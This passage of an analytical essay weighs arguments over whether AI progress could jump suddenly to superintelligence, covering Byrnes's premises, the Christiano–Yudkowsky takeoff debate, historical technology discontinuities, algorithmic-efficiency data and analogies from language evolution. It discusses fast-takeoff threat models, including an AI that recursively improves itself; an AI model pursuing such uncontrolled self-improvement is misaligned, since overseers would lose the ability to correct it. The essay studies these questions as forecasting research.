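That possibility has become more plausible. Systems trained by one general method now write software, pass exams in dozens of subjects and prove theorems, and much of their improvement came from scaling the method up. Byrnes still thinks it is the wrong method. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that no amount of extra data, reinforcement learning or supporting software will let language models found and run large companies by themselves. He states this as a belief without arguing for it there, and expects people to find out fairly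 soon whether he is right.

In a middle case, researchers have most of the algorithm. If today's systems contain fifteen of the twenty ideas that general intelligence needs, the remaining five will improve systems that are already useful. The algorithm would be incomplete, as Premise 2 requires, but Premise 3 would already be false.

AI Impacts would find the argument for a jump compelling if there were a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions caused jumps more often than the historical record suggests. Byrnes's main evidence for simplicity comes from the brain.

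### The human cortex

Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as more or less one learning algorithm, which is much the same everywhere and starts from random connections. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He argues that people who doubt this description should still accept that the algorithm of the whole brain is simple enough to fit in the genome, and that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

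Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. Byrnes reasons that if one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that did everything the cortex does, including language and scientific research. But the existing simulations are toy models with no practical use. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

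This is good evidence that there is an undiscovered algorithm, but weaker evidence that AI needs it. Language models might reach the same abilities in another way, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The argument also doesn't show how many steps it would take to find the algorithm. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, which suggests that the task is hard, but it could be hard because it depends on one elusive idea or on many fairly difficult ones.

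### Twenty innovations

Critics of Byrnes's essay have developed the second possibility, suggesting that a simple core of intelligence could still consist of something like twenty innovations. The number is arbitrary, but the genome has plenty of room for twenty ideas, and the neocortex's six layers, with their different cells and connections, could easily contain six of them. Evolution works by local search, so a genetic change usually spreads only if it helps the animals that carry it. If the brain's algorithm evolved through twenty changes, most of them were probably useful when they appeared. Researchers who had found half of them might therefore have an AI that worked but was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled person.

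Suppose each innovation halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Twenty of them would reduce it about a millionfold, which equals ten years of progress if compute grows fourfold a year. Researchers would get a ten-year jump if they discovered all twenty together, but only six months from each if they discovered them one at a time. Six months is less than half of the lead that OpenAI's o1 had over the older trend in 2024.

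But the innovations needn't be equally valuable. One of the twenty might reduce compute a thousandfold, and the other nineteen together might reduce it by another factor of a thousand. The first would then be worth five years of progress and each of the others about three months. Local search doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that each change was of some use at the time. A change that helped an ape slightly could be worth far more to an engineer.

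Another objection is that engineers copying a brain would add its parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. Steam engines developed from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Parts that were once optional improvements can become indispensable when other parts depend on them.

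The steam engine shows that a gradual origin doesn't guarantee useful partial copies. How much this matters for AI depends on how researchers work. Most test an idea by adding it to a working system and keep it if the system improves. This is also a kind of local search, and it tends to produce working versions along the way. Researchers are more likely to copy parts in an unhelpful order if they reproduce the brain without understanding it. Brain emulation is the extreme case, since an emulation with half its connections missing would probably do nothing useful.

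### The half-Merge dispute

Researchers who study the origin of language have argued over a very similar inference. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick hold that human grammar rests on one operation, called Merge, which combines two items into a set. Merge can turn "the" and "book" into {the, book}, then add "bought" to make {bought, {the, book}}. Because it can apply to its own results, it can build sentences of any length. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which Chomsky and Berwick co-wrote, argues that Merge explains why language is so recent.

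In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky proposed that Merge came from a small rewiring of the brain. They saw no series of small steps from a limited number of expressions to an infinite number, since an animal either has Merge or lacks it.

In *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Martins and Boeckx (2019) called this the "no half-Merge fallacy" and argued that it confuses what a computation does with how a brain carries it out. Mathematicians can define Merge in one line, but brain cells might need many separate changes to perform it. Half of counting or half of walking on two legs is also hard to imagine, but few people would conclude that either began with a single mutation. Martins and Boeckx knew of no new behaviour in any species that came from one mutation alone.

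They also sketched a possible two-step route. People might first have gained the ability to combine separate items, such as "the" and "book", and later the ability to reuse an item from inside a phrase, as English speakers do when they move "what" to the front of a question.

In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) replied that this route doesn't work, because each of the two abilities is Merge with an extra restriction and is therefore more complicated than Merge. A history that began with them would still have to end with plain Merge appearing in a single step. However, they agreed that it is a fallacy to infer the number of evolutionary steps from the formal simplicity of the result. They said they had never made that inference, and that their claim was only about Merge, the simplest combining operation there is. They also agreed that many steps came before Merge.

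Whether Merge is indivisible is disputed. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* objects that the name covers several properties that could exist separately, such as combining exactly two items at a time and applying the operation repeatedly. A version that nests phrases only to a limited depth would be a fairly natural candidate for half of Merge. Palazzolo (2025), in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, proposes that human grammar originated in limited nesting like this, which other animals may also have.

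de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, calculated how likely a single large mutation would be. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a period of about 100,000 years and a breeding population of no more than about 15,000. For one mutation to explain language, it must first occur and then spread to everybody. If a mutation increases its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction *s*, the chance that it spreads through a large population from one carrier is, by their formula, about

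1 − *e*^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)).

Once it occurs, a mutation that doubles the number of offspring (*s* = 1) has about a 49% chance of spreading through the whole population, while one that adds 1% has about a 1% chance. But mutations with huge effects occur so much more rarely that de Boer and colleagues found a single one less likely than a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

This calculation doesn't carry over directly to AI, because researchers can plan several changes together and test them as a set. The comparison is still useful, since both sides of the language dispute reject the step from "the result is simple" to "it arrived all at once". Getting from Premise 1 to Premise 2 requires some further reason to think intelligence is a special case, as Berwick and Chomsky think Merge is.

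### How often technologies jump

One way to judge whether intelligence is likely to be a special case is to ask how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. The researchers found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead of its earlier course. Only ten of these events produced jumps that were both clear breaks from the trend and worth more than a century of progress. Those jumps occurred in twelve of the 38 trends.

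AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or 2% over twenty years, but about 14% of all the progress in the trends came in such jumps. The 14% figure may be a better guide if AI is going to make as much progress in twenty years as other technologies made in centuries.

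The ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) are varied. They include an Egyptian pyramid and the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any earlier one, which lost money for years. Two followed major changes in basic science and are the closest to what Byrnes expects in AI. These were nuclear weapons and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance above 90 kelvin, a much higher temperature than earlier materials allowed.

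The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is closer to the case of the last component. It was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Range had also improved gradually, so the record jumped without a sudden discovery, and someone who had followed both trends could have predicted the jump.

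Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the length of a bridge, than in measures of how well a product does its job. AI Impacts had six trends in overall performance, and none contained a jump of a century or more. General ability at intellectual work looks more like overall performance than a single feature, although six trends are too few to prove much. The survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years.

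Many jumps also marked the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one change coincided with a jump. After the new ceramic, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. If AI follows this pattern, progress could become much faster after a new algorithm even if the algorithm caused only a modest jump.

A sample of technologies chosen for their jumps can't show how often technologies jump in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judges that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, seemed to have had a big jump. The paper guesses that a third of those jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, clear jump, which would be 8% of the technologies.

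These were one person's quick judgements, and some are debatable. For example, the author counted radar as a big jump, although it improved through several versions during the Second World War. The 8% is also the chance of a jump at any time in a technology's history, so the chance of one just as AI reaches human level should be lower. The author still gave AI about a 30% chance of a large, clear jump, partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump in language models. Readers replied that GPT-3's prediction error was in line with the existing trend.

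Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from research on innovation, where most value comes from many small advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he adds that citations are distributed in nearly the same way in every scientific field, with a few papers getting a great many citations but accounting for a fairly small share of the total. He also says that a big insight usually needs many smaller ones to make it work, which spreads out its effects. He accepts that AlphaGo was a large single advance, but thinks it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

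In the same interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate now looks much too long, but AI can progress quickly through many small advances, so the error is only weak evidence against his view of lumpiness.

### How lumpy progress in AI algorithms has been

More direct evidence comes from the algorithms behind language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as using better algorithms or data to reach the same level of capability with less training compute. According to one estimate, the compute language models needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Hundreds of small improvements could easily have produced that reduction.

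Gundlach and colleagues found a much more uneven pattern. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from older LSTM networks to transformers, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the effects overlapped.

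Some changes matter more in larger models. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The table divides this gain on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling counts equally, and converts each part into the number of years compute would take to grow by the same factor at fourfold a year.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total | Equivalent growth in compute |
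|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% | 4.2 years |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% | 11 months |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% | 8 months |

This history is lumpier than Hanson's account of innovation would suggest, since one change of architecture, the transformer, contributed far more than everything else combined. But its effects appeared gradually. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold, equivalent to about three years of compute growth. The most important algorithmic advance of the period was therefore well short of a ten-year jump when it arrived.

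Gundlach and colleagues show that a single big invention can easily look like steady algorithmic progress if its benefits take years to appear. Suppose a company keeps the same transformer design for years and only increases its compute. Its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM using the same compute, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but they show no improvement over an ordinary transformer.

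The exact figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would greatly change the extrapolation. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. The study doesn't test improvements in data, and it ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That is about 20 months of growth, fairly close to o1's 16-month lead on Epoch AI's index.

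Byrnes (2026) uses much of the same evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training at most about ten times as efficient, not counting the transformer itself and the corrected balance between model size and data. He thinks larger estimates include gains from other sources, such as better data and software that makes fuller use of each chip.

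He checks this against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data. These four factors are his guesses, but they show how the cost can fall hugely with only a modest improvement in the algorithm.

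Byrnes concludes that when people adopt a new approach in machine learning, they quickly come close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. If that is also true of the algorithm he expects, little work will remain after its discovery, and takeoff will be sudden. He calls this weak evidence and adds that other fields of AI may have developed differently.

His conclusion also depends on how important the initial discovery is. The history of language models has one large step and many small ones, as he would expect, but the large step, the transformer, equaled only a few years of progress. For his conclusion to hold, premise 2 would have to be true of something much more important. A ten-year jump would require a gain in efficiency about 13,000 times as large as the transformer's in 2017.

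### Simple ideas that people find late

If a simple and extremely valuable algorithm existed, one might expect somebody to have found it already. Byrnes admits that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

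Byrnes's main comparison in 2025 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that remained unproved despite a $1 million prize. He argued that a proof could be hard to find without being long or complicated. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This shows that a problem can go unsolved for generations and then be solved, but it doesn't by itself show that the proof is simple.

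The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better example of an idea that became simpler after its discovery. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together, where each condition involves three true-or-false variables. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. For about 25 years, researchers used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. Meanwhile, they made only slow progress on 3-SAT itself, lowering the best guaranteed running time for *n* variables from about 1.33^*n* steps in 1999 to about 1.31^*n* in the 2010s.

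In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Experts had missed this idea for decades, and it broke a well-defined trend in running times. That makes Premise 2 more believable than the survey of technologies alone suggests.

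The comparison with AI has limits. Most researchers believed the hypothesis, so relatively few were trying to refute it, whereas companies spend billions of dollars a year looking for better ways to train AI. A theoretical jump also need not bring a practical one, because a method that is faster on extremely large problems may be slower on the problems people actually have.

AI also played a part in both results. Byrnes expected language models to help discover a new learning algorithm only the way other research tools do, but AI can now find important ideas that experts have missed. If a simple and much better learning algorithm exists, AI makes it more likely that somebody will find it soon. And if companies search with AI for several years and find only modest improvements, that will be stronger evidence against such an algorithm than the earlier failures of human researchers.

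The results of that search will be harder to judge than a proof, which a computer can check. Researchers have to train a model to find out how good a learning algorithm is, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that the most important changes can look unimpressive in small experiments. Some might even make small models worse. A company could therefore reject the right idea because it never tried it at a large enough scale.

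## Whether earlier, weaker versions would already be useful

Companies are less likely to overlook a new algorithm if a rough version of it is already useful. But according to Premise 3, rough versions of the missing algorithm would be of little use.

### Christiano's argument from slightly worse systems

Christiano makes the best-known argument against Premise 3 in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AGI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and he expects the worse one to bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one.

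Christiano also argues that general ability should arrive early and in a poor form, because developers who want it can accept a slow or expensive system to get it sooner. He suspected in 2018 that people could already build an AI that would eventually learn to do anything, and that nobody did because it would be far too slow. His argument counters the picture of a weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks every year, in which the AI can suddenly learn anything on the day the handicap disappears.

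Even if an AI became general in one step, its usefulness could grow over several years as its cost fell. Suppose the first general AI needs $100,000 of compute to do a day of office work that a person would do for $400, and this cost falls tenfold every year. Hardly anyone uses it at first. After two years it costs $1,000 a day, which some customers would pay for urgent work, and about five months later it is cheaper than the person.

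Investors would also have little reason to wait for the more powerful system. Christiano argues that if a team can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that could transform the world. The earlier investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

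When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this argument in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first in some sense, but denied that they would be almost as valuable. He argued that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability, or even 10% of its effect on the world.

Suppose the final system requires 20 insights and has an ability of 100. An AI that lacks only the last insight would have an ability of 95 if every insight adds the same amount, 50 if every insight doubles ability, 10 if every insight multiplies ability by ten, and zero if nothing works without the last one. Counting the insights doesn't show which of these is right.

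An AI's effects may also be out of proportion to its abilities. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could drive a car to add little to the economy until regulators allowed it on the road, which might take years. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, disagreed in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He listed large industries where regulation does little to stop automation, including warehousing, manufacturing and software.

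Christiano replied that his claim was about what systems can do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology an earlier system would contain. He argued that if some AI could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, another AI could have done so in a month, years earlier, and would have got there first. This version of the argument doesn't depend on counting insights, but it assumes that a slower AI exists and is already good enough to succeed, which Yudkowsky doubts.

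They also disagreed about how long the weaker versions would last. Yudkowsky complained that "before" in Christiano's argument is supposed to mean five years before, when it could mean five days. A system that is 95% as good as the final one can't change the economy if its developers replace it the following week. Premise 3 can be true in practice even if the weaker versions would have been valuable, because nobody has time to use them.

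Yudkowsky compared the final step to an AI system that starts working only when its developers learn about batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network in a stable range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time in individual projects, but thought it was rare for the best system in the world because the leading teams have already found the easy improvements.

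### Four inventions

Yudkowsky supported his reply with several inventions that seemed to have no useful precursors.

The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, the Flyer, made its longest flight in December 1903, covering 260 metres in 59 seconds. Their earlier prototypes were gliders, one of which had travelled about 190 metres in 1902. Yudkowsky pointed out that these prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. The gliders were useful mainly because they taught the brothers how to steer.

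However, the Flyer was hardly useful either. In a further discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra described it as a poor prototype and noted that aircraft had a big effect on travel only after decades of investment. The record for height flown may have jumped in 1903, but few people had been trying to raise it. The Flyer did not lower the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to reduce.

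Yudkowsky thinks the Flyer corresponds to the first AGI. Christiano's view, as Cotra explained it, is that AI has already had its Flyer, perhaps AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger objected that how well a prototype works depends on the technology's physical properties, so a poor first aeroplane doesn't imply a poor first AGI. His objection is fair, and it applies to both sides' use of the Flyer as evidence.

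The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction started up in Chicago in December 1942. When asked whether an earlier pile had almost sustained one, Yudkowsky answered yes, one hour earlier. Enrico Fermi's team had also built more than a dozen smaller piles, which provided measurements but no useful power. The Chicago pile initially produced only about half a watt. It was valuable for what it made possible, including the much larger reactors that made plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also uses fission to argue that a quantity can rise smoothly while its results do not.

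The atomic bomb is a better example for Yudkowsky than the pile, since a bomb with too little plutonium doesn't produce a small nuclear explosion that an army could use. But armies already had other ways to destroy cities. In March 1945, about 280 bombers with incendiary bombs killed roughly as many people in Tokyo as the atomic bomb later killed in Hiroshima. When Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed the atomic bomb, Shulman said that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

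Bitcoin began operating in 2009. Yudkowsky pointed out that no cryptocurrency a year earlier used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Two proposals from 1998, b-money and bit gold, contained many of the ideas, but neither became a working currency. E-gold, a less similar precursor, was very useful. By 2006, its customers, who paid each other in claims on stored gold, were making more than $2 billion of payments a year. The company ran into legal trouble, and Yudkowsky argued that this would have made a 10% better version of e-gold worthless.

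Bitcoin was also worth very little at first. In May 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins, then worth about $40, for two pizzas. Bitcoin's basic design stayed the same, but its value rose gradually because more people wanted it. An invention can therefore be complete and still take years to matter. The need for wider demand is less likely to delay AI's usefulness, since one company can benefit from a capable AI that nobody else uses.

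AlphaFold 2 became useful much faster. In a regular contest to predict protein shapes, DeepMind's first AlphaFold typically scored just under 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins in 2018. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Yudkowsky noted that it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the first AlphaFold was not. Christiano guessed that its value was fairly small, but that now looks too low, since DeepMind has released predictions for about 200 million proteins and two of the program's developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

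Biologists had useful software before AlphaFold 2. Older programs could often predict a protein's shape if somebody had already measured the shape of a close relative, but they were much worse on the proteins biologists most needed help with.

Like AlphaFold 2 and unlike the Flyer, AI is software, so a company can copy it onto thousands of computers as soon as it works. AI Impacts argues that copying can amplify a jump but can't create one. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but most of those machines already have one nearly as good. Copying would matter a great deal if the first useful version of a new algorithm had no predecessor nearly as good.

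### Paying to reach a threshold

Some improvements are worth little until they cross a threshold. As AI Impacts notes, boats can improve steadily for years before one can reach the next island. But the group argues that people spend heavily to cross a valuable threshold early, which evens out value for money. It gives the example of faster guns. If a faster gun is a hundred times as useful as a $100 one but costs $9,000, buyers get only about 11% more value per dollar.

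Even without heavy spending, the benefits of crossing a sharp threshold can grow gradually. Suppose a boat can carry ten tonnes, and improvements to its hull reduce the supplies needed for a voyage to an island by half a tonne a year. Once the crew needs only ten tonnes of supplies, they can reach the island but can't bring anything to sell. A year later they can bring half a tonne of goods, and a year after that, one tonne. But if the island belongs to whoever lands there first, the crew can gain all of it on the first voyage, before they can carry any goods.

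Most uses of AI are more like the trade, since a second company can also earn money from an AI that writes software. The scenarios that worry Yudkowsky are more like the race to claim the island. A weak AI that was only just able to outcompete every rival would be worth a great deal to whoever controlled it, however expensive it was to run. Even then, the prize would give others a reason to spend more and build such an AI sooner.

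This works only if people know where to spend the money. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's picture leaves no room for secrets, meaning promising paths that almost nobody has noticed. In that picture, nobody could spend $1 billion on the path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Yet the Wright brothers accounted for a tiny share of all research on travel, and the first nuclear pile for a tiny share of all military research.

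Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo. Many companies were investing in better software, but no other team as large as AlphaGo's, with similar computing power, was building a system like it. Christiano answered that individual programmers or small groups had written the previous Go programs, so a large laboratory could improve on them quickly. He thought the jump was equal to only a few years of progress. By the time of AGI, he expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars, leaving fewer easy gains. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

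Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, much as Christiano expected. But most of that money goes to language models and the data centres that run them, so a researcher with a very different method could still be in the Wright brothers' position.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, which Christiano considered almost useless when it came out. He predicted that it would improve smoothly, perhaps earning up to $10 million a year at first and doubling annually. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. Christiano greatly underestimated the growth. Four doublings from $10 million make $160 million, but by late 2025 Anthropic's programming tool alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. He was right, though, that programmers would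 pay for a long series of weaker assistants before they had very good ones.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology humans have, but nowhere near 10% of humans' effect on the world. About seven million years of evolution separate the two species from their common ancestor. Astral Codex Ten compares the 500 million years of animal history with the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s. On that scale, seven million years is about one year of AI research. The blog calls this comparison forced, but if it held, an AI at a chimpanzee's level would have very little time to affect the economy before human-level AI arrived.

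Christiano's reply that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability rests on a more general claim that traits improve gradually when evolution selects for them, but can change abruptly when it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have hired them much earlier, while its products were still mediocre, and its sales would have grown as the products improved.

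AI Impacts concludes that, if Christiano is right, breeding animals for human-like achievements should be able to produce creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that resemble humans but are somewhat less capable. It adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and other ways of sharing knowledge, rather than to vastly better individual minds.

Yudkowsky replies that some modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain must bring a huge range of new abilities with it, whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains could later build nuclear power stations. Evolution makes such changes by adding a fairly small number of genes. He grants that AI may follow a somewhat different path because developers are aiming for generality.

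Human evolution is good evidence that a modest change can yield wide generality. Premise 3 also requires half of that change to be of little use to someone seeking generality, and human evolution is much weaker evidence for that. Evolution would not have kept a crude ability to do science unless it helped animals reproduce, but a company might sell an AI system with that ability.

The way culture spreads gives some reason to expect a threshold anyway. Suppose each generation copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill disappears the first time the copying fails. It then lasts an average of

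1 / (1 − *p*)

generations. That is 10 generations if *p* is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. Better copying would therefore bring accelerating gains even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. On the other hand, the first animal with a talent for language has nobody to talk to. Evolution may have neglected language for a long time for that reason, which wouldn't stop a developer from giving it to many AI systems at once.

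It is also unclear how much of the change came from a better algorithm. Shulman doubts that the human brain is strong evidence of a fundamental innovation in "software", as opposed to more neurons and gradually increasing selection for thought, communication and culture. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly with the number of neurons to the power 1.6, while in primates the power is about 1.1. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain about 40 times heavier but a primate's only about 13 times heavier. Humans may mostly have taken this primate advantage further.

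By this point Yudkowsky was placing an important innovation, one that let later brains benefit more from growing larger, well before chimpanzees, somewhere between dinosaurs and the ancestors of some primates or birds. Cotra asked in Shulman and Yudkowsky's discussion why the equivalent step in AI should still be ahead. It could have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to change each parameter during training. If so, the human case would be at least as good evidence for continued scaling as for a missing algorithm.

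Christiano's contrast between evolution and developers also has a weakness. Developers want useful systems, but a language model's initial training rewards only accurate predictions of the next token. Abilities such as translation and programming came as by-products, much as science did for humans, so a new ability might appear unexpectedly. Still, developers test their models for useful abilities and change the training when one is missing, while chimpanzee evolution had no equivalent process.

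Yudkowsky thought AI might reach roughly the level of a chimpanzee without having much economic value, because chimpanzees don't have much either. Shulman expected a lot of economic value before AGI, from systems that made up for weaker general intelligence with advantages such as enormous experience. Language models have so far matched what Shulman expected. They learn from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and people pay for them despite their weaknesses.

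### Whether a breakthrough would be a coincidence

Shulman also objected that a breakthrough without useful precursors would require a coincidence. He already expected very fast progress around the time of AGI, because AI would help to improve AI software and chips. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he called a massive algorithmic leap at exactly the same time a "separate, additional miracle". At the average rate in AI Impacts' survey, a large, clear jump has only about a 0.5% chance of falling within any particular five-year period.

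Bensinger questioned why the history of ships and bridges should matter. He argued that whether an undiscovered algorithm can do scientific reasoning with little compute is a fact about computer science, and would be the same if bridges had developed differently. Yudkowsky strongly agreed. Cotra answered that the survey measures how often somebody finds a huge improvement to a technology that many people are already trying to improve, and that AI and bridges are both such technologies, even if they have little else in common.

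Yudkowsky's view also suggests a more direct reply to Shulman, which is that the two events would happen together because they have the same cause. He expects the first AI with a real core of general intelligence to be the first that can keep improving itself at a growing rate, since the ability to reason about anything includes the ability to do AI research.

That reply works only if AI needs the missing algorithm before it can greatly speed up AI research. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that today's language models can already provide some of the speed-up. If research continues to accelerate without the algorithm, something else will have to explain why the algorithm is discovered during the same few years.

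The acceleration could be that explanation, because faster research would find a missing algorithm sooner. But it would also make the jump smaller relative to the trend. If research were moving ten times faster, an algorithm worth ten years of progress at the old rate would be worth only one year at the new rate.

### Combining a new method with language models

Unlike the Wright brothers, AI developers can also use a weak version of a new method by combining it with AI that already works well. In a 2025 argument with Byrnes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he expected an early version of a brain-like algorithm to be less efficient than the final one, and that developers might first use it together with language models. The hybrid would improve on existing systems and so continue the old trend, perhaps at a faster rate.

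Greenblatt thought developers could train almost any new system partly by having it imitate the enormous amount of text and code people have written. The human brain may not learn much this way, but engineers could modify its algorithm to use the data. The resulting hybrid would become useful earlier, while its new component was still weak.

Byrnes replied that imitation would interfere with understanding. A language model that repeatedly sees people say something in a certain situation during training starts to say it in that situation too. A thoughtful person who hears a friend say something odd may instead ask what the friend means. Byrnes expected that giving this person a module that made them repeat whatever they heard would make it harder for them to understand. He agreed that predicting what a friend would say is helpful, but he distinguished this from automatically saying it oneself.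 He therefore expected a hybrid to be no better than a language model, and probably worse.

Byrnes was also sceptical that developers could add only parts of the brain's design to a language model. He thinks the cortex contains the crucial algorithm, while the brain's other useful methods, such as learning from rewards, are already familiar to AI researchers. On this view, the familiar methods don't need improving, and the cortex's algorithm wouldn't work if developers added only part of it.

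Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat what they have seen. Training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other tasks, and people also learn a lot from examples without consciously thinking about who produced them. The important question for him was whether developers could find any way to benefit from human data, even if the brain's own algorithm could not use it directly.

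The history of Go supports Greenblatt here. The original AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, learned first by imitating human games and then by playing against itself. Imitation was very useful in the early versions, although AlphaGo Zero did not need it. But Go is much simpler than the whole range of intellectual work, and both programs used neural networks that could easily learn by either method.

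Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that those programs already played fairly well, so the comparison implies that language models will automate a good deal of human work, and so change the world, before a new method overtakes them.

The two parts of a hybrid also don't have to share a training process. A weak brain-like system could look up facts with a language model, as people do, or suggest new approaches when the language model couldn't solve a problem. Byrnes's objection to imitation doesn't rule out this kind of hybrid. The hybrid would be useful if the brain-like system had even one valuable ability that language models lacked, such as learning a new skill from very little practice.

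If no combination works, better language models will make Premise 3 easier to satisfy. In 2019, a new method that could write a competent essay would have been astonishing. Now it would have to outperform very capable language models at something before customers cared. As existing AI improves, a rival method can develop further before it affects what the best AI can do.

Even if earlier versions of a new method are useless, their successors won't necessarily cause a jump. Suppose language models score 170 on Epoch AI's index and gain 14 points a year, while a new method starts at 100 and gains 50 points a year. The new method is useless to customers for almost two years, until both reach about 197. After that, the best score rises more than three times as fast as before, but it doesn't jump. Christiano expected this kind of crossover, in which a faster-growing technology changes the speed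 of progress when it catches up. To produce a jump, the new method would have to go from well below language models to well above them in a single step.

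## How far the first useful version would be from superhuman ability

Under Premise 4, only a small gap in research, compute and time separates the first useful version from superhuman ability. This rules out the possibility that a new method overtakes language models, does the work of a competent office worker, and then improves only slowly for ten years.

### Byrnes's estimates

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence. At the upper end, fifteen researchers could do the work in two years. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario in which language models take over AI research, and attributes to it an estimate of millions of person-years for the same gap.

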